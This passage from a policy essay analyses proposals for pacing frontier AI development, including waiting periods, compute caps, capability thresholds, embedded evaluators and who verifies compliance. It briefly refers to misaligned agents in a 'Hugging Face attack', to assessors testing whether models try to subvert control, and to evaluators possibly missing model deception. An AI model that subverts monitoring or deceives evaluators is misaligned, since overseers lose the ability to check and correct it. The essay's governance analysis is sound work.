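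The agreement must also deal with what developers learn while they are stopped. Alaga and Schuett worry that developers who can't train large models will improve their methods on small ones, then combine all the improvements in a sudden jump when the pause ends. Banning research during the pause would prevent this, but it would also prevent the safety work that the pause is supposed to make time for. Some safety work also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer, which makes it both safer and more useful. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power for safety research during a pause, and setting a maximum for the capability it may add. Even so, researchers will remember some of what they learned, and an agreement can't control that. This knowledge, like the computing power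 that builds up during a pause, is a reason to limit the size of the first models trained afterwards.

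## Limits on the rate of AI development

When a pause ends, developers may jump ahead using the chips and ideas they saved up during it. Pacing avoids this jump by slowing capability growth instead of stopping it. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours and models become dangerous at 160 hours. If horizons double every four months, models reach that level in about 13 months. If developers limit themselves to one doubling every eight months, it takes about 27 months. This gains as much time as a 13-month pause, and researchers can study new models along the way.

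OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers could agree to limit growth in frontier capability to a certain rate per year, with a new organisation backing the agreement, but it didn't propose a rate. More recently, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing, roughly, as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level.

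Some supporters of pacing want to prevent a sharp acceleration, not slow down from today's speed. The AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that takes the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as they were before October 2025, so a limit set at the earlier speed would cut the company's pace almost in half, while one set at today's speed would require no change.

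### What the employees asked for

The word "pacing" caught on after *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories warn that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

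The signatories of this modest request include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Their signatures are good evidence that industry leaders want the option to slow down, but give little reason to think those leaders would agree on when to use it.

The signatories' personal comments differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" and says companies must coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, and wants laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. He might accept a limit on the rate of development that Gao would consider far too weak. Edward Hughes, of the company Inherent, wants time to understand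 how AI will change society, which could take much longer than fixing a model's misbehaviour.

### The September essay and the replies

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei went further than the statement he had signed and called on companies to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He said he did not want companies to halt training.

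Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thought some forms of coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons, but he didn't want to wait for new laws. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime.

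Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, posted that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. The plan was also easy to agree with, since a company could support "pacing" without accepting any particular speed.

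Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which collects critical reactions, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the laboratories to police themselves without a cartel or anyone's permission, and that President Trump dismissed the idea with "whoever wins AI, wins". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic days before the essay appeared, accusing the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*, he said he wanted companies to agree not to enter dangerous territory without transparent outside auditing. Coxon's proposal is closer to a coordination point than Amodei's three steps because it makes the limit depend on reaching a dangerous level.

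### Five principles for a law

Amodei supplied more detail on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei calls an early outline of possible legislation. The law would cover companies that develop AI at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles:

1. Companies assess a model's risks before releasing it, and also when they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. They disclose serious incidents that their models cause.
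2. A government agency or a licensed third party tests models and audits companies. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its release, training or internal use, following a clear procedure.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
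5. If a model reaches a certain level of capability without matching safety and security, the authorities can block its training or deployment.

The first three principles would mostly give regulators information, though the second also lets them stop a model. The fourth and fifth limit the pace of development. The fourth imposes a delay that ends automatically unless somebody extends it, while the fifth imposes a stop that lasts until the company meets a standard.

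Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also says companies should stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed the law. For example, a developer that waited its 90 days and then carelessly released a dangerous model could still be held liable.

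### How much a waiting period delays

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei doesn't think current models can do this but expects they may be able to in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from growing out of control. The wait also gives people time to study a new model before it shapes the next one.

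Suppose Cedar finishes training a model. With the new model's help, Cedar's engineers need 90 days of research to design its successor and then 90 days to train it, so Cedar produces a new generation every 180 days. If all research stopped during the waiting period, a 14-day wait would lengthen this cycle by 8%, to 194 days, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it by 50%, to 270 days.

In practice the research wouldn't stop, because Cedar could keep using its previous model. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of W days costs

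delay = W × (1 − 1/*s*)

since the old model does 1/*s* of a day's work on each day of waiting.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait | Length of cycle with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 8 days | 188 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 30 days | 210 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 60 days | 240 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 81 days | 261 days |

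A waiting period therefore slows development only a little when the new model is slightly more useful than the old one, and much more after a big jump. This is useful because big jumps are probably the most dangerous. It also suggests that Anthropic's 14-day rule slows the company very little. If a new Claude speeds up research by a tenth, Anthropic loses about a day of progress. Its researchers still get two weeks to study the model, which may be the better reason for the rule.

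The length of the wait matters far more if AI comes to do nearly all of the research. If each model could build its successor in ten days, a developer could complete 36 rounds in a year. A 14-day wait before each round would reduce that to 15, and a 90-day wait to three. Older models could keep making improvements during each wait, but they couldn't draw on the newest model's abilities. A 14-day wait would therefore be a weak limit on runaway self-improvement, and a 90-day wait a strong one. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

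A legal waiting period would be fairer if it applied to every model above a stated capability level. Anthropic's rule covers models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same test and required a 90-day wait, Cedar, which finished first on 1 January, would have to wait until 1 April. If Birch finished an equally capable model on 15 February, that model would not advance the frontier, so Birch could use it at once, 45 days before Cedar could use its own. Few companies would want to be first under such a law. With a capability threshold, Birch would also have to wait 90 days, until the middle of May.

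### Anthropic's delayed model

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Amodei as aiming to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment". He says no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. Mynavi News notes that small-scale research continues in the meantime.

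Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work, after moving dozens in the preceding months. They include several of the most senior people working on capabilities, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). These moves may slow Anthropic for longer than the six-week delay does. Small-scale research done during the delay could improve the eventual training run, but the staff who move won't be available to work on later models unless Anthropic moves them back.

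Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. That is a lot for Anthropic to give up, but it may not slow the frontier much. If Google is four weeks behind Anthropic and doesn't slow down, a six-week delay by Anthropic would put Google two weeks ahead and delay the most capable model by only four weeks. Constantin notes that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

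In a post that Freedom Bunker reproduces, one critic accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and rebranding the failure as "heroic moral restraint". The same article mentions that Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus in late October that it had postponed pretraining a frontier model for more than a month to protect the weights better against theft. This is some evidence against the accusation, because the company had given much the same reason a month earlier, in a document where a false statement could lead to lawsuits. Outsiders still can't tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November.

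### Capping computing power or requiring safeguards

A government could slow AI research more directly by limiting the chips that companies use for it. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total computing power an AI company can use for internal research and development, rather than taxes on AI use, bans on new data centres or six-month pauses in training. According to the essay, these alternatives all have significant downsides.

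Suppose an AI developer, Alder, uses 50 units of computing power to serve customers and 50 for research, and a government caps research at 30. The cap doesn't affect service to customers, but Alder's training runs, experiments and AI systems that do research must now share 30 units. The cap therefore limits how many of those AI systems Alder can run, which a cap on the size of a single training run would not do.

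Better methods would make this cap less effective, as they do with limits on training compute, so the regulator would have to keep lowering it to hold research back. The regulator would also have to check that Alder wasn't running experiments on the chips it claimed were serving customers.

Amodei's fifth principle requires safeguards at capability thresholds rather than a cap on compute. This gives a company a reason to do safety work, because a company with good safeguards can carry on while a careless one has to stop. Under a compute cap, both slow down by the same amount. But somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which is harder than counting chips. The requirement also doesn't guarantee any slowdown, because a company that meets every standard in advance can pass through the thresholds as fast as its research allows.

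People who mainly worry about careless developers should probably prefer the safeguards. Those who think society can't adapt to very fast progress, even from careful developers, have more reason to want a cap. A law could combine the two by capping research and raising the cap by a fixed amount once a company shows that its safeguards match its models.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond people's control if it is vastly beyond their understanding. An obedient system could present plans that nobody can evaluate, and people would be approving them on trust.

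They propose two principles. First, there should be limits on how smart superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to people. These limits would rise with human capabilities and with confidence in safety, security and alignment. Second, a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. In a post that NDTV Profit reproduces, Altman says he expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the near term. Later, he says, society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

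Capability thresholds limit how capable AI gets, so they control its speed only indirectly. If developers need six months to demonstrate safeguards at each level, AI can advance one level every six months. If they need only a week, the thresholds barely slow anyone. If nobody can ever demonstrate the safeguards for a level, the limit becomes a permanent ban above that level. Altman and Brockman seem to accept this, writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

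The first principle is harder to turn into a rule than the second. OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, is useful for comparing models, but it isn't an obvious way to measure how far a model exceeds people. It is also unclear what would count as growth in human capabilities. If people understand a model only with the help of another AI system, their capabilities have grown in one sense, but they have also become more dependent on AI.

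| | Amodei's proposed law | Altman and Brockman's shared standards |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A significantly more capable frontier model starts the waiting period; certain capability levels bring safety standards into force | Successive capability thresholds, based on perplexity and other evaluations |
| Response | Wait 60 to 90 days before the model helps improve the next generation; meet the safety standard for its level | Demonstrate sufficient safeguards, at first for monitorability, before going further |
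| Enforcement | The authorities can block training, internal use or release | Not specified |
| Role of government | Writes the law, tests models or licenses testers, and can extend the wait | Not specified, though society should decide how far AI exceeds people |

OpenAI's proposal and Amodei's differ mainly in who decides. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement between laboratories, and doesn't identify who would verify compliance with a limit or what would happen if a laboratory broke it. Altman and Brockman want common standards so that cautious developers aren't at a competitive disadvantage, but without penalties, a developer that ignored the standards would still gain an advantage over cautious ones. Amodei's proposal is better on this point, though Congress could take years to pass it.

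The proposals could work together, with legislators using thresholds that the companies had already tried out among themselves. According to Diario TI, Amodei welcomed OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores as a step towards a common measure of capability. Perplexity would be a poor basis for the waiting period, though, because it doesn't measure the capabilities a model gains after pretraining.

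### One calendar for every developer

Another proposal would put all frontier developers on the same yearly schedule. Before training a new model, each developer registers a plan with a regulator, describing how it expects the model to behave and the conditions under which the developer would stop training. On 1 January the regulator raises the limit on the size of training runs. It treats all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived together, then spends six months testing them. On 31 December it approves the models that behaved as expected and showed no sign of misalignment or deception. Developers can then sell them with few restrictions, and alignment researchers have a year to study them. If no model passes, the size limit stays the same until one does.

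The schedule greatly reduces the reward for finishing first. A developer that trains its model in one month by cutting corners gets approval on the same day as one that takes six. Under a waiting period, a developer that finishes sooner also ends its wait sooner, so it still benefits from speed. The regulator could also let rivals examine each other's models and point out problems, which they would have good reason to do. A developer that refused to take part couldn't sell its model in the United States, and few companies would spend billions on a model without access to that market.

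A regulator could instead raise the limit by about 10% a month, which also roughly triples it in a year. Each generation of models would then be a smaller jump from the last. But developers would no longer all start and finish together, and whoever started a training run first would have an advantage again.

Like other limits on training size, the schedule does not account for gains from better methods or from further training after pretraining. Internal use is a more serious gap, because a developer that could use its model for its own research while waiting for approval might spend six months using it to help design its successor. The schedule would therefore work better if the waiting period also covered internal research, perhaps until the regulator approved the model.

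### Incumbents writing their own rules

The most common criticism of Amodei is that he is asking for rules that suit Anthropic. When he proposed mandatory testing for advanced models in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules aimed at developers who can afford large legal teams let incumbents write them and keep everyone else out. Le Pogam also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports.

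Part of this criticism has a good answer. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up that makes videos wouldn't have to wait 90 days. Anthropic itself would bear much of the burden, because in the formula above, a company loses more time to a waiting period the more its newest model speeds up research. Amodei also wants to keep civil liability and let states pass stricter laws, which a company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to request.

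The criticism is stronger on the details. Anthropic could accept thresholds and safeguards that it already meets but a new competitor would need years to meet. A company with hundreds of safety staff can also produce a risk assessment more easily than one with ten. Legislators could reduce this problem by having people without a stake in any developer write the tests, and by publishing the reasons for each threshold. As for Le Pogam's worry about officials, Amodei does ask for a clear procedure before they block a model. A right of appeal and a deadline for each decision would also help.

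A proposal can be right even if the people making it stand to benefit. If frontier developers are the main source of the danger, they will be among the few people who know enough to describe it, and they will always have something to gain from how they describe it.

### Exemptions that weaken the limit

During Anthropic's 14-day wait, the new model can still work on safety and security. This exemption is necessary because researchers would otherwise lose the model's help with the work the wait is meant to make time for. But safety research and capability research overlap. If the model designs training exercises that teach its successor to follow instructions more reliably, it helps with alignment and also makes the successor a better product. A company could prevent the worst abuse of the exemption by keeping the results of exempt work out of its next model until the wait is over. Embedded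 evaluators could check what the model worked on.

The words "significantly more capable" could create a bigger loophole. Suppose a law applied only to models at least 25% better than the last one on some index. A developer could train ten models in a row, each 10% better than the one before, and end up with a model 2.6 times as good without ever waiting. The law should therefore measure the gain since the last model that went through a waiting period, so that the third model would trigger a wait.

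Forethought suggested a different exemption, for a speed limit that a company sets for itself. The company would work out how fast it could safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would put it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Few companies would promise more than this on their own. But when rivals are only months apart and each considers itself the most careful, the exemption could apply nearly all the time. A speed limit set by law would make the exemption unnecessary, at least among the developers the law covered.

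Even a rule without exemptions can fail if companies obey it only on paper. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and sees the same weakness in audits. Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another of its own, which he takes as a sign that it will prepare one submission for the law and a different one "for real" if it has to. The waiting period is harder to game because a company's computers will usually have a record of whether it used the model for research on day 30.

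### Whether only a ban is enough

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to Amodei's essay the same night, writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If no amount of preparation would let people control such a system, slowing development would only delay the catastrophe.

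Amodei opposes even a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, people would lose great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason concerns whether a ban would work, and it loses its force if every country joins. The third concerns whether a ban is needed, and Amodei offers little support for it. thezvi complains that he explains neither why he believes AI can be built safely nor why he expects he would notice if he were wrong. thezvi also wants him to state whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, which would show how much of the disagreement is about China.

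Freedom Bunker reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, said Amodei shouldn't be leading Anthropic if he sincerely thinks AI could wipe people out. Amodei could reply that other companies would build the same systems without him, perhaps less carefully. That is an argument against one company quitting, but not against a ban that applies to all of them.

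A ban on models "too powerful for humans to control" would still need most of what a coordination point needs. A court couldn't apply that phrase until someone defined a test and a threshold score. A threshold set too low would ban useful models that people can control, while one set too high might let a developer build an uncontrollable model legally. The regulator would also want a safety margin below the threshold and would have to test models during training.

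Casar's position is closer to Altman and Brockman's than it sounds, because both would forbid AI beyond a certain level until a condition was met. Casar and Sanders would require Congress to repeal the law, while Altman and Brockman would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, though they haven't said who would judge them. Someone who expects a reliable method of control within ten years might prefer OpenAI's limits, since they would rise once developers had that method. But if companies are likely to claim too early that their safeguards are sufficient, there is good reason to want Congress to decide.

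Supporters of a ban could still welcome a waiting period, because it would delay the models they want to outlaw while Congress debated. Or they might oppose it if they thought a mild law would make legislators feel they had already dealt with the problem.

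## Who decides and who checks

Amodei wants officials to have the power to block dangerous models, and OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate safeguards before crossing a threshold. Either way, somebody has to declare that a model has reached the threshold, somebody has to tell the other developers, and somebody has to check that they respond as promised. Alder, Birch and Cedar gave the first task to their testing institute, but their agreement named nobody to check that all three had stopped training.

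### Declaring, telling and checking

Whoever declares that a model has reached a threshold needs access to the model and should have no strong interest in the answer. A developer has complete access and could make the declaration within hours, but it has a very strong interest in the answer. Developers do sometimes decide against their own interests, as OpenAI did when it placed Astra at its Critical level. Developers make most of these decisions today. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that around the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's employees decided how to test a model of unknown capability, whether to supervise it, and how quickly to resume work afterwards.

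A shared auditor, as in the mutual-auditor version of a coordinated pause, has less to lose from an honest answer, but it sees only what its contracts allow. An industry body knows the technology well, but its members are the companies it would rule on. Alder's delegate might welcome a finding that Cedar has to stop, at least if Alder could keep working. A government agency can have a legal right to demand access, and it answers to courts and a legislature, but it hires slowly and companies may challenge its rulings.

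Rivals could also test each other's models. Business Standard reports that Elon Musk wants developers to give competitors access before a release so that they can look for security risks. Competitors have the skills and would look hard, but they would be better at providing evidence than at judging it, because they gain customers when a rival's release is delayed.

Speed matters most when telling the other developers about a finding. If they must stop within seven days of the finding, they can't wait three weeks to hear about it, which is how long OpenAI took to announce its October restart. A developer could phone its rivals the same day, if it wanted to. A shared auditor could send them all the same short notice, as could an industry body over a secure channel. An agency might have to follow a formal procedure first, but it could penalise a company that ignored the notice.

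Checking a developer's response to a crossed threshold takes weeks or months of access to its data centres, records and staff. A developer's statement that it has stopped is some evidence if an executive could be prosecuted for signing a false one, but rivals would want more. An industry body would probably have to borrow inspectors from its members, who would then learn each other's secrets. An auditor can station its own people at each company. A government agency can do that too, and can also compel testimony and impose fines.

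| Body | Access | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | Complete | None | Hours, if it is willing | To its board, its shareholders and the courts |
| Shared auditor | Whatever its contracts allow | Good if no developer can dismiss it alone | Days to weeks | To the developers that hire it, unless a law gives it public duties |
| Industry body | Whatever members volunteer | Poor, because members run it | Fast for messages, slow for disputed rulings | To its members |
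| Government agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Good towards developers, less so towards politicians | Slow unless it already has staff and a procedure | To the legislature and the courts |

No single body is best at everything, so it may make sense to split the work. An auditor could run the tests and monitor the pause, and an agency could make the formal declaration and punish breaches. The industry body would then only need to carry messages and help write the test conditions.

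### The Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause

One contract made very large sums depend on a level of AI capability. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

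The charter's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", was too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars. The companies later defined AGI by profit instead. According to a December 2024 report by The Information, which Willison quotes, they agreed in 2023 that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

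Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, though someone would still have had to estimate how much the systems were able to earn. Profit would be nearly useless as a safety trigger, because an unreleased model that can break into most computer networks earns nothing, while a harmless one that writes advertisements might earn a great deal.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and remain the only cloud provider offering OpenAI's models through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use them). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

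A panel to verify OpenAI's declaration of AGI made sense because OpenAI gained from declaring it, and Microsoft needed protection against a premature declaration. Under a pause agreement, a developer would lose by declaring that it had reached the threshold, so it might keep quiet, and a panel that can only verify declarations might never meet. The panel would need the power to open a case itself and demand the evidence.

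In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that their definition of AGI and the process for declaring it hadn't changed. On 27 April they announced new terms. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. OpenAI had never publicly declared AGI under the clause.

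The companies replaced a capability trigger with dates and a cap, probably because those are much easier to plan around. The sums at stake would also have made any ruling very hard to reach. If a ruling moves $50 billion from one company to another, each can justify spending up to $500 million to improve its chance of winning by one percentage point. That would pay for many lawyers and expert witnesses, and for years of delay. A coordination point would face less of this pressure if its first steps were cheap, such as extra testing, because companies would have little reason to spend so much to avoid them.

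The way the clause ended also shows a weakness of contracts, which is that the parties can usually agree to change them. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar are all at 150 hours and want to avoid stopping. They could raise their threshold to 320 hours in an afternoon, and nobody outside the agreement would have a say. An agreement meant to protect the public should therefore require the consent of somebody who isn't a developer, or at least a long period of public notice, before the parties can weaken it.

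### Evaluators inside the companies

Anyone who judges whether a developer has crossed a threshold needs access, and embedding evaluators within companies is the most serious attempt so far to provide it. In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. The company announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive such access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks,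 incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover.

Other evaluators work under more restrictive terms than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a tier between SecureBio's and METR's, in which evaluators would get more information than SecureBio does and could publish without approval.

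Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is surely that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their examiners, and banks don't. Bank regulators can also punish a bank, while METR can only publish its findings.

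Clubic also explains that METR can't see the architecture because evaluators may work for other companies too, and Anthropic fears leaks. For the same reason, METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. A shared auditor would make this problem worse, because it would work for every rival at once. One solution is for the auditor to have a separate team at each company and for the teams to share only test scores. But if the teams can't discuss how they tested, their methods may diverge, and their scores will no longer be comparable.

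METR's report on research acceleration was an early test of the publishing terms. Anthropic redacted the report heavily, but METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether a finding depended on redacted information. This may be enough for a trigger, since Birch only needs to know the auditor's verdict on Cedar's model. But it would be asking a lot of Birch to give up billions of dollars on the auditor's word.

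*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles that OpenAI published for safety assessors in September, including time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could otherwise exploit, but when the finding is that a model has crossed a threshold, it would only postpone the joint response. An agreement could avoid this by having the adjudicator announce the crossing at once and publish the details later.

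On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ greatly.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
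| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can withhold information and selects the staff Apollo speaks to |
| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication of results on models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

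In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit.

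The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit for a coordination point. In the invented agreement, the Cedar model that reached 170 hours was unreleased, so under Transluce's terms an evaluator could have reported the result to a committee at Cedar's parent organisation but not to Alder or Birch.

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that it declined. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of right, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its own work, essential to the deal. During a pause, an employee's tip about a secret training run would be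 very valuable, but under these terms the company running it could delay the tip's publication.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI control so much of what assessors see. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the assessors have published support much of the criticism. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. The pilots could still become what Altman promised, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

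Even with full access, evaluators may not have enough people. Mother Jones notes that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and handed much of the reading to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An evaluator who has to trust AI systems to report on other AI systems might miss the kind of deception a pause is meant to prevent.

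#### Testing a model without seeing it

Evaluators may be able to run some tests without seeing a developer's secrets. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The test used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read.

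AVERI and Google both approved the code that would run in the enclave, and the hardware confirmed that it was running that code and nothing else. Google then loaded its encrypted model weights, and AVERI loaded its encrypted questions. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. Google therefore didn't see the questions beforehand, and AVERI didn't see the weights.

This would suit an adjudicator that wants to keep its tests secret from three suspicious companies. But running a fixed list of questions is much simpler than running a month-long research task that requires tools and internet access. The enclave also can't show that the model inside is the developer's best one. If Cedar loaded last year's model, the result would be wrong even though the test ran correctly, so somebody would still have to inspect Cedar's records.

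### The Frontier Model Forum and a standards body

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious channel for developers to tell each other their results. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern in frontier models. If a member found that its new model could plan a cyber-attack, it could use this channel to warn the others. But the agreement covers only information sharing, so a member that receives a warning can carry on as before.

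The Forum's role is growing. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies in the White House Accord agreed in December to coordinate through the Forum, and stressed the need for standards to audit internal safeguards. An industry body is well placed to set such standards, because its members know how small differences in tools or attempts change a score. However, it would be a poor choice to decide that one of its own members had to stop.

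*An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* (2023) proposes bringing developers and outside evaluators into one organisation to address problems including too little variety among evaluators, badly allocated effort and races to the bottom. A consortium could stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, since all the auditors would belong to it. Without voting rules that keep developers from outvoting the evaluators, it would have the same weakness as the Forum.

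In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe, according to Business Standard. Of the proposals for a shared body, this is the closest to a coordination point, because the same organisation would run the tests and could call for a joint response.

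Somebody would have to define "severe" as a number, which would take bargaining. Testing before release would also come too late if a developer had already used the model for months to help build the next one, so the body would need to test models when training ended, as the institute does for Alder, Birch and Cedar. It could coordinate a slowdown only if developers had agreed beforehand to obey it or a law required them to.

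### The White House Accord

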